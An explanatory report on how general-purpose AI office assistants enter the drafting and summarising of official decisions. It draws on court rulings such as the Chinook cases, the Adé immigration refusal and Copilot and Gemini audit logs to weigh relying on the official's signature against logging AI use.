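# Tracking AI drafting and summarising in official decisions

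## How AI assistance enters official documents

Incidental AI assistance is the use of a general-purpose AI tool to draft, summarise or reword text in work that leads to an official decision, where the institution has not adopted a system to make that decision. The tool is usually an office assistant, meaning one built into office software or used beside it, such as Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. A benefits officer who pastes a file into ChatGPT and asks for the main points is using incidental assistance, as is a policy adviser who has Copilot tidy a briefing for a minister.

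Generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, has "quietly become part of daily life for many EU civil servants", according to *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), a short account from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. An official still decides and signs, and the finished letter looks much as it would have ten years ago. Neither the applicant nor a judge can tell from the page alone whether a person or a machine chose which facts to mention.

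A hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, sometimes reveals that AI was used in a document. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases that embarrassed governments. In England, West Midlands Police included in a report a football match that Copilot had invented. Readers can catch a fake citation by looking it up, but they can't detect a lopsided summary this way if every sentence in it is true.

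### From case file to signed letter

Most official decisions come at the end of a series of documents. The case file holds everything the agency has on the matter, including the application, evidence, correspondence, and notes of calls and meetings. Somebody condenses the file into a summary or chronology and, in larger matters, somebody writes a briefing with options and a recommendation. Once the decision-maker has settled the outcome, somebody drafts the reasons, which set out the facts, the rule and how the rule applies to those facts. Then the agency sends a signed letter. One person may write all of these documents in a small office, but in a ministry five people may share the work, and the person who signs the letter may have read only the last two documents.

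Each step discards material, and few people go back for it. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins argues that officials decide from material someone has already selected and ordered, and that the next reviewer tends to start from the accepted summary rather than the source. He draws on 17 years in British policing and safeguarding work and offers no data, but many people who have taken over a long file will recognise the pattern.

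Staff can use an AI office assistant at every step of producing a document. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK Department for Business and Trade, has the clearest inventory of these uses. The department gave 1,000 staff a Copilot licence in late 2024 and asked them to note each use in a diary for one week. Only 32% returned a diary, so the counts are better evidence of how staff used Copilot than of how much they used it.

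| Where the assistant enters | What the official asks for | Uses noted in the diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | A transcript or summary of a meeting | 234 |
| Searching | Existing information or resources | 57 |
| Summarising | A shorter version of emails and other messages | 153 |
| First draft | An email; a report or briefing | 167; 114 |
| Rewording | Edits to a document; a check of grammar, tone or spelling | 92; 89 |

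Meeting notes come earliest in the decision process, though they look like the most clerical item here. The note of a home visit or telephone interview goes into the case file as evidence, and everyone who handles the case later works from it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey covering ten countries, that staff in social welfare and housing use generative AI less than most public employees but report high use of it for minutes.

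Norway's welfare administration is piloting generative AI to help caseworkers draft letters, summarise regulations and search internal guidance, according to *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026). The study includes interviews with 31 public servants and experts in eight administrations. One project manager said that when short of ideas for an email, they would "let it produce the whole email".

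AI assistance can also contribute to the legal reasoning in a decision. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an internal control office in a Brazilian health department where officials put legal questions, without personal details, to an assistant customised with the office's own legal texts. The assistant returns an outline of the legal grounding, and the official finishes the decision outside the tool, adding the facts of the case. The paper states that "at no point was AI the author of the document". That is a fair description of who completed the text, but the outline still has considerable influence on which rules the official considers.

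### The housing file

An invented example, the housing file, shows how the steps fit together.

A family applies to a city council for priority rehousing. The application and its attachments run to 60 pages: the form, the tenancy papers, a year of letters to the landlord about damp, a rent account, notes of two telephone calls, and a hospital consultant's letter about the daughter's asthma. A housing officer with a full caseload asks the AI assistant in her word processor to summarise the file in one page. She skims the summary, corrects a date and sends it to her manager. The manager reads the summary but not the file, and refuses medical priority. The officer then has the assistant draft the refusal letter, and the manager signs it.

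The council never bought a system to decide housing applications. Both officials would say that they did the deciding, and they would be right. Still, the outcome could have turned at any of these points:

1. The request. The officer asks for "the key facts on eligibility". Had she asked for the evidence of medical need, she would have received a different page.
2. Wrong text. The page gives the family's rent arrears as £1,400. The rent account in the file shows that they cleared the debt in March.
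3. Omission. The consultant's letter, which links the asthma to the damp, is on page 43 of the file and nowhere in the summary. Every sentence in the summary may be true.
4. Emphasis. The letter does reach the summary, but as "the applicant reports that her daughter has asthma", in the last line, below a paragraph on arrears. A consultant's finding has turned into a mother's claim.
5. The officer's check. She could have caught any of this and caught one date. Her correction makes the page look checked, and the file keeps no sign of what she changed.
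6. The refusal letter. The manager's reason was half a sentence in an email. The assistant expands it into three paragraphs, one of which begins "You supplied no medical evidence". That is now the council's stated reason, and the one the family has to answer if it asks for a review. If the draft also leaves out the deadline for asking, a wrong decision may simply stand.

Hopkins summarises the third and fourth points: "Nothing must be factually wrong for the record to become misleading." He adds that an organisation that does not count quiet corrections like the officer's cannot tell a reliable tool from one whose errors careful staff keep fixing.

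### Systems that agencies adopt to decide cases

Most existing rules are about automated decision systems, which are different from AI used for drafting and summarising. An agency buys or builds such a system and approves it to score, sort or decide cases, such as a model that estimates the likelihood of fraud or one that recommends approving or denying a benefit. A purchase leaves records that an auditor can request, including a contract, a budget line and often an impact assessment.

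Canada has defined which uses of AI its rules cover more carefully than most countries. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and report on them publicly, even where an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers scores, recommendations and summaries of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. It excludes brainstorming and drafting documents because these activities do not affect anyone's legal rights. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024) explains that summaries are covered because they can affect how an officer "views and decides on a case".

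Under those rules, the directive would clearly cover the one-page summary in the housing file. The refusal letter appears to fall outside it as drafting, though the letter fixes the reasons on which the family's rights depend. The directive covers systems that a department develops or procures, and the assessment starts when somebody proposes one. This leaves a more practical gap, because the housing officer did not propose a system but clicked a button in software that the council had bought for writing letters.

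Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers at the British Home Office have had a tool that summarises interview transcripts, alongside an older one that searches country policy. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their case, and has not entered either tool in the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) points out that claimants can correct the record of the interview but cannot see the summary that the decision-maker reads.

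The Home Office adopted AI tools for asylum casework, so their use there is not incidental. Open Rights Group campaigns against the tools, and its account should be read with that in mind, but it learned through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests when the department introduced them and how many summaries staff had checked. It could ask about the tools because they have names. To request information about a housing officer's AI summary, someone would first have to suspect that the summary exists.

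### Approved use and recorded use

Much of the public discussion uses the term shadow AI, which here means the use of AI tools at work that the employer has not approved. Other definitions are looser. The law firm CMS, in *Shadow AI* (2026), applies the term to use without the employer's "knowledge, approval, or oversight", which combines three things that often occur separately. For example, an employer can approve a tool without knowing what staff do with it.

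Unrecorded use is AI use, approved or not, for which the institution keeps no retrievable trace tied to the decision. General usage data is not enough. During its pilot, the Department for Business and Trade had a Microsoft dashboard that showed the share of licence holders active each week and in each application, but the department had to ask people to fill in diaries to learn what they were using Copilot for. A similar dashboard might show the council that staff used Copilot in Word on Tuesday, but not that the summary in this family's file came from Copilot.

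| | Recorded | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The council licenses the assistant, and the housing file contains the officer's request, the summary as generated and her edits. | The council licenses the assistant. The officer pastes the summary into the file as ordinary text. |
| Unapproved | The officer uses her own ChatGPT account and says so in a note on the file. | The officer uses her own ChatGPT account and tells nobody. |

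The two cells on the right produce identical files. Whether the council had paid for the licence makes no difference to the family or to a court. The UK Ministry of Defence seems to belong near the top right. Citing a freedom of information response, Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. Some teams may keep their own notes, but the ministry has no central place to look them up.

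Approval is also less clear-cut than it looks in a table. Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (members of the lower house of parliament) that Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to generate answers with AI. The same licensed tool can therefore be approved for one task and forbidden for another. In the United States, the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency used ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the agency's own block. This was approved use under the definition in this report, but Bloomberg Law covered it under the headline *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026). The approval does not establish whether anyone could link that use to a particular document.

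Staff move between these categories throughout the day. Mikalef and colleagues describe employees who switch between official and commercial tools according to convenience, partly because the official ones do less. Boucher, Tangi and colleagues write in *GenAI in the shadows* that such adoption "can bypass the organisation itself", and Esnaashari and colleagues found individual use ahead of organisational adoption in every region they surveyed. The usual remedy is to buy everyone a licence, which is sensible for data protection because it gives the employer some say over where personal information goes. In the table, this moves staff from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left.

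### Automation bias and influence

A record would show that AI text was there. Whether the text mattered is another question, and it needs two more terms.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, quotes in full the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two errors. A commission error is acting on output that is wrong, as when a manager refuses a request because the summary lists arrears that no longer exist. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the manager doesn't think about medical evidence because the summary mentions none. Omission errors are harder to spot when reviewing a summary, because no sentence in it prompts the reviewer to check.

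The strength of the tendency seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people expect to be for the result, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Fluent prose might make it worse by sounding more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls that concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

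Influence is the difference between the decision made with the AI text and the one the same official would have made without it. The amount of AI text in a document is a poor guide to this influence. If the manager would have refused the family anyway, the assistant had no influence on the outcome, even if it wrote every word of the letter. The influence could be large even with no AI text in the document if the officer had read the summary, discarded it and typed her own page in the same order with the same gaps. Influence can also improve a decision. A summary that mentioned the consultant's letter in its first line might have saved a claim that a tired officer would have missed.

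The manager decides only once, so there is no second decision to compare with hers. Experiments can provide that comparison. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students prescribed with correct computer advice, with incorrect advice and with none, so that the researchers could compare the errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses another method, taken from earlier work, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then sees wrong output and changes their mind. Neither method can be applied to the housing file afterwards, because the manager formed no view before she saw the page and no second manager decided from the 60 pages. The council could get a fair approximation by asking somebody to decide again from the full file, but few bodies would do that for every refusal.

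People who accept all of this still disagree about what institutions should do. Some would rely on the official who signs, who is responsible for the text whatever tool produced it. Others would log AI use as it happens, so that the file shows where each passage came from. A third group would require officials or agencies to declare that they used AI in a document or decision. A fourth would test the whole process by comparing decisions made with the assistant against decisions made without it.

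## The case for relying on the official who signs

People who would rely on the official who signs see an AI draft as like any other draft prepared for an official. In their account of office work, a clerk writes up the facts, a junior adviser drafts the letter from a template, a lawyer changes a paragraph, and someone with authority signs. Nobody records who wrote which sentence. Sign-off, the act by which an official adopts a document or decision as their own, settles who answers for it, and a clerk's having written part of it has never been much of an excuse.

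A garbled letter that loses a family its housing claim does the same harm whether a person or an AI tool wrote it, and tracking AI would not help the family if a person did. Tracking could even weaken responsibility, because an official could blame the tool for any passage the log shows it wrote. It also requires someone to decide what counts as AI, in software that offers spelling correction, autocomplete and full drafting in the same menu. A rule that the signatory answers for every word avoids that problem and won't need rewriting when the software changes.

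Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) takes this position publicly. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) suggests that its minister say trained officers make all refusals and "remain accountable for outcomes".

### The rules behind the signature

A signature carries legal weight because of older rules about who may decide and how. The person the law appoints to decide a case must consider it personally. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Livestock agents were challenging rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed for them, and alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. The court held that they were entitled to a decision from someone who had considered the evidence, though subordinates could take, sift and analyse it first.

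The dispute returned to the same court in 1941, after the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary under oath about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The justices said this questioning should never have happened, because courts should not probe an official's mental processes. American law therefore requires officials to consider cases personally but makes it hard to find out whether they did.

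In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister backed a grant of land to Aboriginal claimants after his department's brief left out a mining company's submissions about the harm to its interests. Chief Justice Gibbs, in Australia's High Court, accepted that ministers may rely on summaries, but a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact has failed to consider that fact. The court held the decision invalid. On that reasoning, omitting the consultant's letter on page 43 of the housing file would be a legal problem for the council, whether a person or an AI wrote the summary. The time an official spends on a file can also be evidence of whether they considered it properly. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), an Australian appeal court overturned two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both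 files.

A decision-maker also needs legal authority to hand a decision to somebody else. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that the suspension of several dockers was void because a port manager had imposed it and only the board had that power. The rule is less strict for large departments. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the same court accepted that officials may decide in a minister's name, since no minister could attend to everything and the minister still answers to Parliament.

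An AI model is not an official and holds no delegated power, so it can prepare a decision but not make one. The line between preparing and deciding is less clear. A manager who signs whatever the assistant produces has arguably let it make the decision. The mostly unresolved questions in Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* include how far a tribunal may delegate to AI, and whether fairness requires a human member to draft the decision or only to arrive at it.

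Defenders of sign-off rely most on the last rule, which concerns reasons. In Canada's leading case, *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a decision rests on a coherent chain of reasoning and whether the facts and the law justify it. Judges do not reweigh the evidence, and the person challenging the decision has to show a flaw serious enough to matter.

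The test does not depend on who wrote the text. In November 2026 a Federal Court judge, Angus Grant, applied it to a passage whose origin nobody could explain. A division of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board had stripped a man of refugee status over a conviction in Hungary for harassing his former partner. The case depended on whether harassment was a "serious" crime, and the board's member answered with a quotation attributed to an earlier Federal Court ruling. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Grant found the quotation did not appear in any of the court's rulings and sent the case back.

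Nobody had raised AI in the proceedings. The man's lawyer told Mach he suspects carelessness with a large pile of case law, and the board said it directs members not to use AI in writing decisions. Grant called it "completely unclear" how the citation had come about. This is close to an ideal case for the sign-off view because he did not need to know.

### Chinook in the Federal Court

Canadian judges have considered this argument unusually often because of Chinook, a tool that visa officers were using before ChatGPT existed. Chinook runs on Microsoft Excel and displays information from the immigration department's case management system in a form that officers find easier to read. According to Mondaq's *Use of AI in Canadian Immigration*, officers use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits, and usually note its use in the case file.

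Canadian Immigrant (2021), a magazine for newcomers, described how an officer using Chinook could review several applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches. Officers could also set "risk indicators" and "local word flags" to pick out applications of concern. Chinook also helps officers prepare reasons, and most of the litigation comes from this use. The department maintains that the tool contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. If so, Chinook is closer to a bank of form letters than to an AI assistant.

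The leading ruling is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a business installing and servicing elevators and escalators. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022. In the notes, the officer objected that the business plan projected profits of over $540,000 in the first year without evidence of a single client, and that it budgeted for an office but not a warehouse.

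Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had helped to reach the decision and that this was unfair. He added that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Henry Brown rejected both points. The evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. Brown agreed that it "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", which is more than the department concedes about Chinook. He held that this made no difference because a court asks whether the decision is reasonable given the record, and to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

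That conclusion was easy to reach because the officer's notes discussed this particular plan in some detail. Brown also applied two rules that favour the signatory. Canadian courts presume that a visa officer has reviewed all the evidence unless someone shows otherwise, and the officer need not mention every document. Together these rules can hide an omission, because if a summary drops a document, the officer's reasons will not mention it, and a judge may take the silence to mean that the officer read the document and gave it little weight.

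Applicants who challenged the Chinook tool itself repeatedly lost. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes *Raja* (2023), where the applicant argued that the assessment was unfair because Chinook extracted information and generated notes so quickly. The court wanted evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss something important, and the applicant had none. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes a later ruling in which the court dismissed another complaint about Chinook as speculation, citing *Haghshenas*, *Raja* and two further decisions to the same effect.

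Applicants who attacked the reasons did better. Karas and Asadi discuss three refusals of study permits that the court set aside:

- In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond did not object to boilerplate as such, but he found the reasons illogical.
- In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant had explained her study plan and change of career, and the reasons did not answer her. Grammond did not find that Chinook had caused this. He did accept that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.
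- In *Mehrara* (2024), the officer doubted the logic of a career plan without dealing with detailed evidence that explained it. Justice Battista found no sufficient link between Chinook and the error, and did not need one.

Here the sign-off view worked as its supporters say it should. The department lost when its reasons were bad and won when they were adequate, whatever software the officer used. This also gave the department an incentive to check its text, since a refusal that ignores the applicant's evidence may have to be decided again.

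The problem is what the losing applicants had to prove. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, the department in *Ocran* (2022) had neither kept the Chinook spreadsheets nor included them in the record it gave the court, and the judge left open whether it should have. In *Mehrara*, Battista held that he could review the decision without such material, but cautioned that systematically deleting it may not be best practice, particularly where risk indicators are present. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the ruling from the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, sums up what applicants are entitled to know about the use of such tools as "not much at all". Karas (2026) makes the same complaint from practice in *AI and accountability*, writing that applicants must show how the technology affected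 their case but often cannot get the information to do so.

The Chinook rulings are also an unreliable guide to generative AI. A spreadsheet can hide a document or supply a stock sentence, but it takes the facts it displays from the case system and doesn't make them up, as a language model can.

### The Adé refusal

Kémy Adé is a French health scientist with a doctorate from the Sorbonne in the immunology of ageing. In February 2026, while she was a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University in Ontario, the immigration department refused her application for permanent residence, saying that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. According to the refusal letter, those duties included "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building control and robot panels. In the newspaper column *When AI gets it wrong*, the Canadian lawyer Powell (2026) notes that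 Adé had never done such work and had not described it in her application.

The *Toronto Star* first reported the case in March. A disclaimer at the bottom of the refusal letter stated that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all generated content, and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the *Star* as saying that this was believed to be the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal.

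The department does not appear to have explained publicly where the panel builder's duties came from. Many readers will assume that the AI invented them, as Slashdot did in its headline and as Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, did when he said that "it hallucinated my client's job description". Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) gives the fullest account of the *Star*'s report, though it gets Adé's nationality wrong. It quotes the department as responding that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in the decision-making, which does not address the source of the duties.

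A hallucination is a reasonable guess, but other explanations are possible. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, says that the department referred to a completely different occupation code from the one on Adé's application. Somebody could have entered the wrong code by hand. Software, or an officer copying and pasting, could have put text from another applicant's file into hers. The officer's request to the tool and the tool's output would probably show what happened, and Vukelic said he "would love to see what the officer saw".

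The department's statements about its own rules do not help much. In a written answer to Parliament in November 2024 (openparliament.ca, 2024), it said that it used no external generative AI tools in support of decisions on applications. According to the minister's briefing note of February 2026, the department does not allow generative AI in support of such decisions at all. The same IRCC note lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use, and describes a new in-house chatbot that helps staff with writing, editing, summarising and analysis. After the Adé story, the department told New Canadian Media (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*) that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application.

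These statements are consistent only if preparing material for a decision does not count as supporting it. IRCC draws roughly that line in its first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published in the same month as the refusal. It classes creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". The federal guidance on automated decisions treats summaries differently, as the housing file showed. The line is especially hard to maintain in Adé's case because the description of her duties was the ground for refusing her, and the decision was largely settled once the letter described her as building robot panels.

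The IRCC strategy contains sensible safeguards. The department promises to keep a human in the loop, to identify AI output as coming from a specific system, and to check AI-generated information "against reliable sources". It also accepts responsibility for everything AI does. The disclaimer on Adé's letter seems to have been an attempt to keep some of these promises.

The case gives the sign-off view mixed support. The reasons stated something false about Adé's working life, which she was best placed to notice. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file without anyone having to establish what caused the error. Review of reasons should work this way, though Adé also had a lawyer.

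The officer's check did much worse under either explanation. The letter went out under an official's authority, but nobody had effectively compared its central claim with the file. If AI produced the duties, an officer certified them as verified when a comparison with the application would have shown they were wrong. If a person typed or pasted them, the official responsible for the refusal let through a description that had nothing to do with the applicant.

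### Adoption and examination

The Adé case illustrates the main objection to relying on sign-off, which is that a signature shows that someone adopted the text, not that they examined it. Canadian immigration lawyers have some evidence that examination can be brief. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that, judging by internal figures, officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. That is little time to review a business plan. Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, described to Daily Hive a case in which the refusal reasons carried the same timestamp as the processing of the application. Both lawyers act for applicants, and a timestamp may record only when someone saved the notes.

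Reading a summary more slowly would not fully answer the objection, because it cannot restore what the summary omits. Bellissimo (2026) argues elsewhere that case summaries, refusal templates and platforms such as Chinook structure the information that reaches the officer.

Defenders of sign-off reply that a signature was never proof of reading. Ministers have always signed letters they only skimmed, and the law holds them answerable for those letters without monitoring how they read them. A log of AI use would not prove that anyone had thought about the case either. It might record that the housing manager opened the summary for 90 seconds, but not what she was thinking, and American courts have good reasons for refusing to ask. If officers sign too quickly, the remedy is to give them fewer files or discipline them. In the meantime, courts can overturn decisions whose reasons do not fit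 the evidence.

Much of this argument is right. Whether answerability makes officials read carefully is a question for experiments, but nobody has proposed a log that would replace their reading. The argument is strongest where the mistake appears in the letter, as it did for Adé and for the man with the phantom citation. It also depends on people challenging their refusals. New Canadian Media reports that for most applicants refused on a complete file, the only route left is judicial review, which is costly and adversarial.

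The department has made refusals somewhat easier to challenge. Haghshenas complained that he had not received the officer's notes with his refusal, and the Federal Court told him that applicants who want the working file must ask for it. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department now includes the officer's decision notes with the refusal letter. An applicant can see more of the reasoning, though not what was left out of a summary the officer read.

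The comparison with a junior's draft also fails for omissions. A manager can ask a junior what she left out and why, and a court can sometimes hear evidence from her. The housing officer may remember clicking the button, but she cannot say why the assistant left out page 43. Different juniors miss different things, whereas a whole department may use one assistant with the same settings. If it tends to leave out medical letters, it may do so in hundreds of files, and a judge who sees only one file will have no reason to suspect a pattern.

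*Peko-Wallsend* suggests how far the sign-off view can accommodate this. The mining company won because it could show what the minister's brief contained and what it lacked. Had the department thrown the brief away, the company would have had only a signed decision and an assurance that the minister had considered everything. Someone who holds the signatory responsible can therefore support keeping whatever the signatory read. The housing council would then file the one-page summary the manager received, just as a careful office would file a junior's memo, with or without a note of who or what had written it.

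## The case for logging AI use as documents are written

If the council files the page that the manager read, a judge can see that the consultant's letter is missing from it, but not why. The AI assistant may have left the letter out, or the officer may have cut it to make the summary fit, and she may have forgotten by the time anybody asks. People who favour logging want the software to record which happened while she works.

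Supporters of logging want a provenance log, a record of which parts of a document came from which person, tool, prompt (the request a user types) and source. Most offices already have an audit trail, a system's automatic record of who did what and when. It may include the text of prompts and outputs, or show only that an exchange took place.

Supporters argue mainly that an AI assistant's output should be saved when it is produced, which software can do easily. Six months later nobody can reliably recreate it, because the same request can produce different text and the vendor may have replaced the model. A watermark, if the text has one, could show at most that a model wrote the words, not what the officer asked for.

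### What each level of detail shows

A minimal log records only that somebody opened an AI tool. The council can use it to see that AI could have had a part in the housing refusal, and to identify other refusals that might be worth checking. The council can learn little else from it, because the officer may have been using the tool to fix the grammar of another letter.

Saving the prompt and the output shows what the officer asked for and what she received, and it is the most useful addition for the housing file. A reviewer can see that she asked for "the key facts on eligibility" and that the page she got back never mentioned the consultant, so it was the assistant that left the consultant out, not the officer.

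A list of the files the assistant read shows what material it had. If the consultant's letter is a separate scan and isn't on the list, the assistant never had it, and the council should look at how staff save medical evidence. If all 60 pages are in one PDF, the list shows only that the assistant opened the PDF, not what it did with page 43.

The log can also record which output the officer pasted into which document, which ties the AI use to a particular decision. Without that record, the council must match chats to letters by comparing times and guessing.

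A record of the officer's edits shows whether she corrected the text. Here she changed one date. An unchanged sentence looks the same in the log whether she checked and accepted it or never read it.

The approval entry shows who adopted the document, as a signature already does. It also records which version the manager had in front of her and whether she opened the underlying file. A full log of the housing file might look like this.

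| Time | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:02 | Officer opens Copilot in Word | Tool opened |
| 10:03 | "Summarise this file in one page. Give the key facts on eligibility." | Prompt |
| 10:03 | Copilot reads Application_bundle.pdf | Files read |
| 10:04 | 410 words, saved in full, including "The applicant has rent arrears of £1,400" | Output |
| 10:06 | Officer pastes all 410 words into Summary.docx | Text pasted |
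| 10:09 | Officer changes "12 January" to "21 January" | Human edit |
| 10:10 | Officer sends Summary.docx to manager | Circulation |
| 15:31 | Manager opens Summary.docx | Material seen |
| 15:50 | "Write a refusal letter. Reason: no medical priority." | Prompt |
| 15:51 | Three paragraphs, saved in full, including "You supplied no medical evidence" | Output |
| 15:53 | Officer pastes the letter into Decision.docx and changes nothing | Text pasted; human edit |
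| 16:20 | Manager signs Decision.docx | Approval |

An AI wrote the most damaging sentence in the letter, and two people let it through. The log has no record of the manager opening the 60 pages. A lawyer for the family would want to know both facts, and so would a head of housing deciding whether to retrain the officer or change the template for requests.

The log does not show that the £1,400 is wrong, so someone still has to compare the summary with the rent account. The log also cannot show whether the summary influenced the decision, because it records only that one decision.

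### What Microsoft and Google record

Copilot and Google's Gemini both produce logs, mainly for security and compliance staff. Microsoft logs Copilot use automatically for any organisation that has auditing switched on. Each entry identifies the user, the time, the app and the files Copilot used for its answer, so the council could learn that the officer used Copilot in Word at 10:03 and that it read the application bundle. The entry also includes identification numbers for the prompt and the response, but not their text.

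Microsoft keeps copies of prompts and responses outside the log, in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Neither the user nor an administrator is meant to open this folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, which organisations use to find documents for legal cases. Someone reconstructing the housing summary would need the log entry, the mailbox copy and permission to search both.

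How long this material lasts depends on settings that a housing department may never have discussed. *Control 3.1*, an independent compliance guide by judeper, puts the default life of the log entries at 180 days. The organisation sets a retention policy for the text of prompts and responses, but Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* says that policies written before Copilot had its own category do not cover it unless an administrator selects it. If the council chose to keep prompts for 30 days, Microsoft's worked example implies that they would be permanently deleted by about day 38. A family that found a lawyer in the third month would get a log entry proving that an exchange took place, but not what it contained. A legal hold prevents this only if someone imposes it before the text is deleted.

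Google's arrangement is broadly similar. According to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*, administrators can review how users generate and summarise text with Gemini in Docs, Sheets and Slides. In 2024 Google's separate log for Drive, its file storage, began recording each time Gemini reads a file, and in 2025 Google announced an equivalent for Gmail messages. Logs for Gemini Notebook, where users ask questions about a set of documents, began to reach customers only in September 2026. Administrators can retrieve the prompts themselves from Vault, Google's archive. AGAT Software, which sells a monitoring product built on Vault, notes that Vault exports prompts from the Gemini app only for staff who have a Vault licence.

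Both companies can therefore record that the tool was opened and which files it read, and with the right settings they can also record the prompt and output. A Copilot log entry does not show whether the officer pasted the output into Summary.docx or changed a date. Word's version history may hold successive drafts, which someone could compare with the saved output by hand to check one disputed refusal, but it would be unrealistic to do this for a thousand.

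The logs also have gaps. Microsoft notes that Copilot entries do not identify the device, and that auditing does not work for Copilot in Teams meetings when transcripts are off. Meeting notes, the most common use in the British business department's diaries, are therefore among the easier uses to leave unlogged. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that users had also found Copilot's audit records incomplete before Microsoft corrected the problem.

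An employer can pay Microsoft to log the use of outside services such as ChatGPT through the employer's browsers and network. These logs do not normally cover a personal account on a personal phone. They also miss cases where an officer reads a summary on one screen and types her own version on another, because she pastes no text. Vendor logs work best for staff who use the approved tool in the approved way, and an auditor who treats them as a count of all AI use will undercount it.

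### What many logs show together

Each log explains one decision, and several thousand together can show how a tool and its users behave, which no single signature can do. The best example comes from medicine. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) used the audit logs of a large New York health system to study 75 clinicians whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. The logs ran from October 2023 to August 2024 and covered more than 55,000 messages.

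The study was possible because the software separately recorded each way a clinician could start a reply. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* explains that a clinician who saw a draft could press "Start with Draft", begin a blank reply or use the usual reply screen. Clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one.

The researchers could then answer questions that are hard to answer with a survey. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined the instructions it gave the model. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones. The median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of about 7%. The system also wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so clinicians had a lot of text to skip. Without logs, a manager would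 have heard only that staff had an AI drafting tool and that replies were somewhat faster.

These figures measure how often clinicians started a reply from the draft, not how much the draft influenced what they wrote. They leave out a clinician who reads the draft, takes its main point and starts a blank reply, and they include one who presses the button and then deletes every word. The time saving is also uncertain, because the clinicians chose which messages to answer from a draft and may have picked the easy ones. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, an earlier study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying.

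Other hospital studies come closer to showing what the human contributed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Researchers commonly measure the amount of editing by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A low edit distance can mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it, so somebody has to check a sample against the source.

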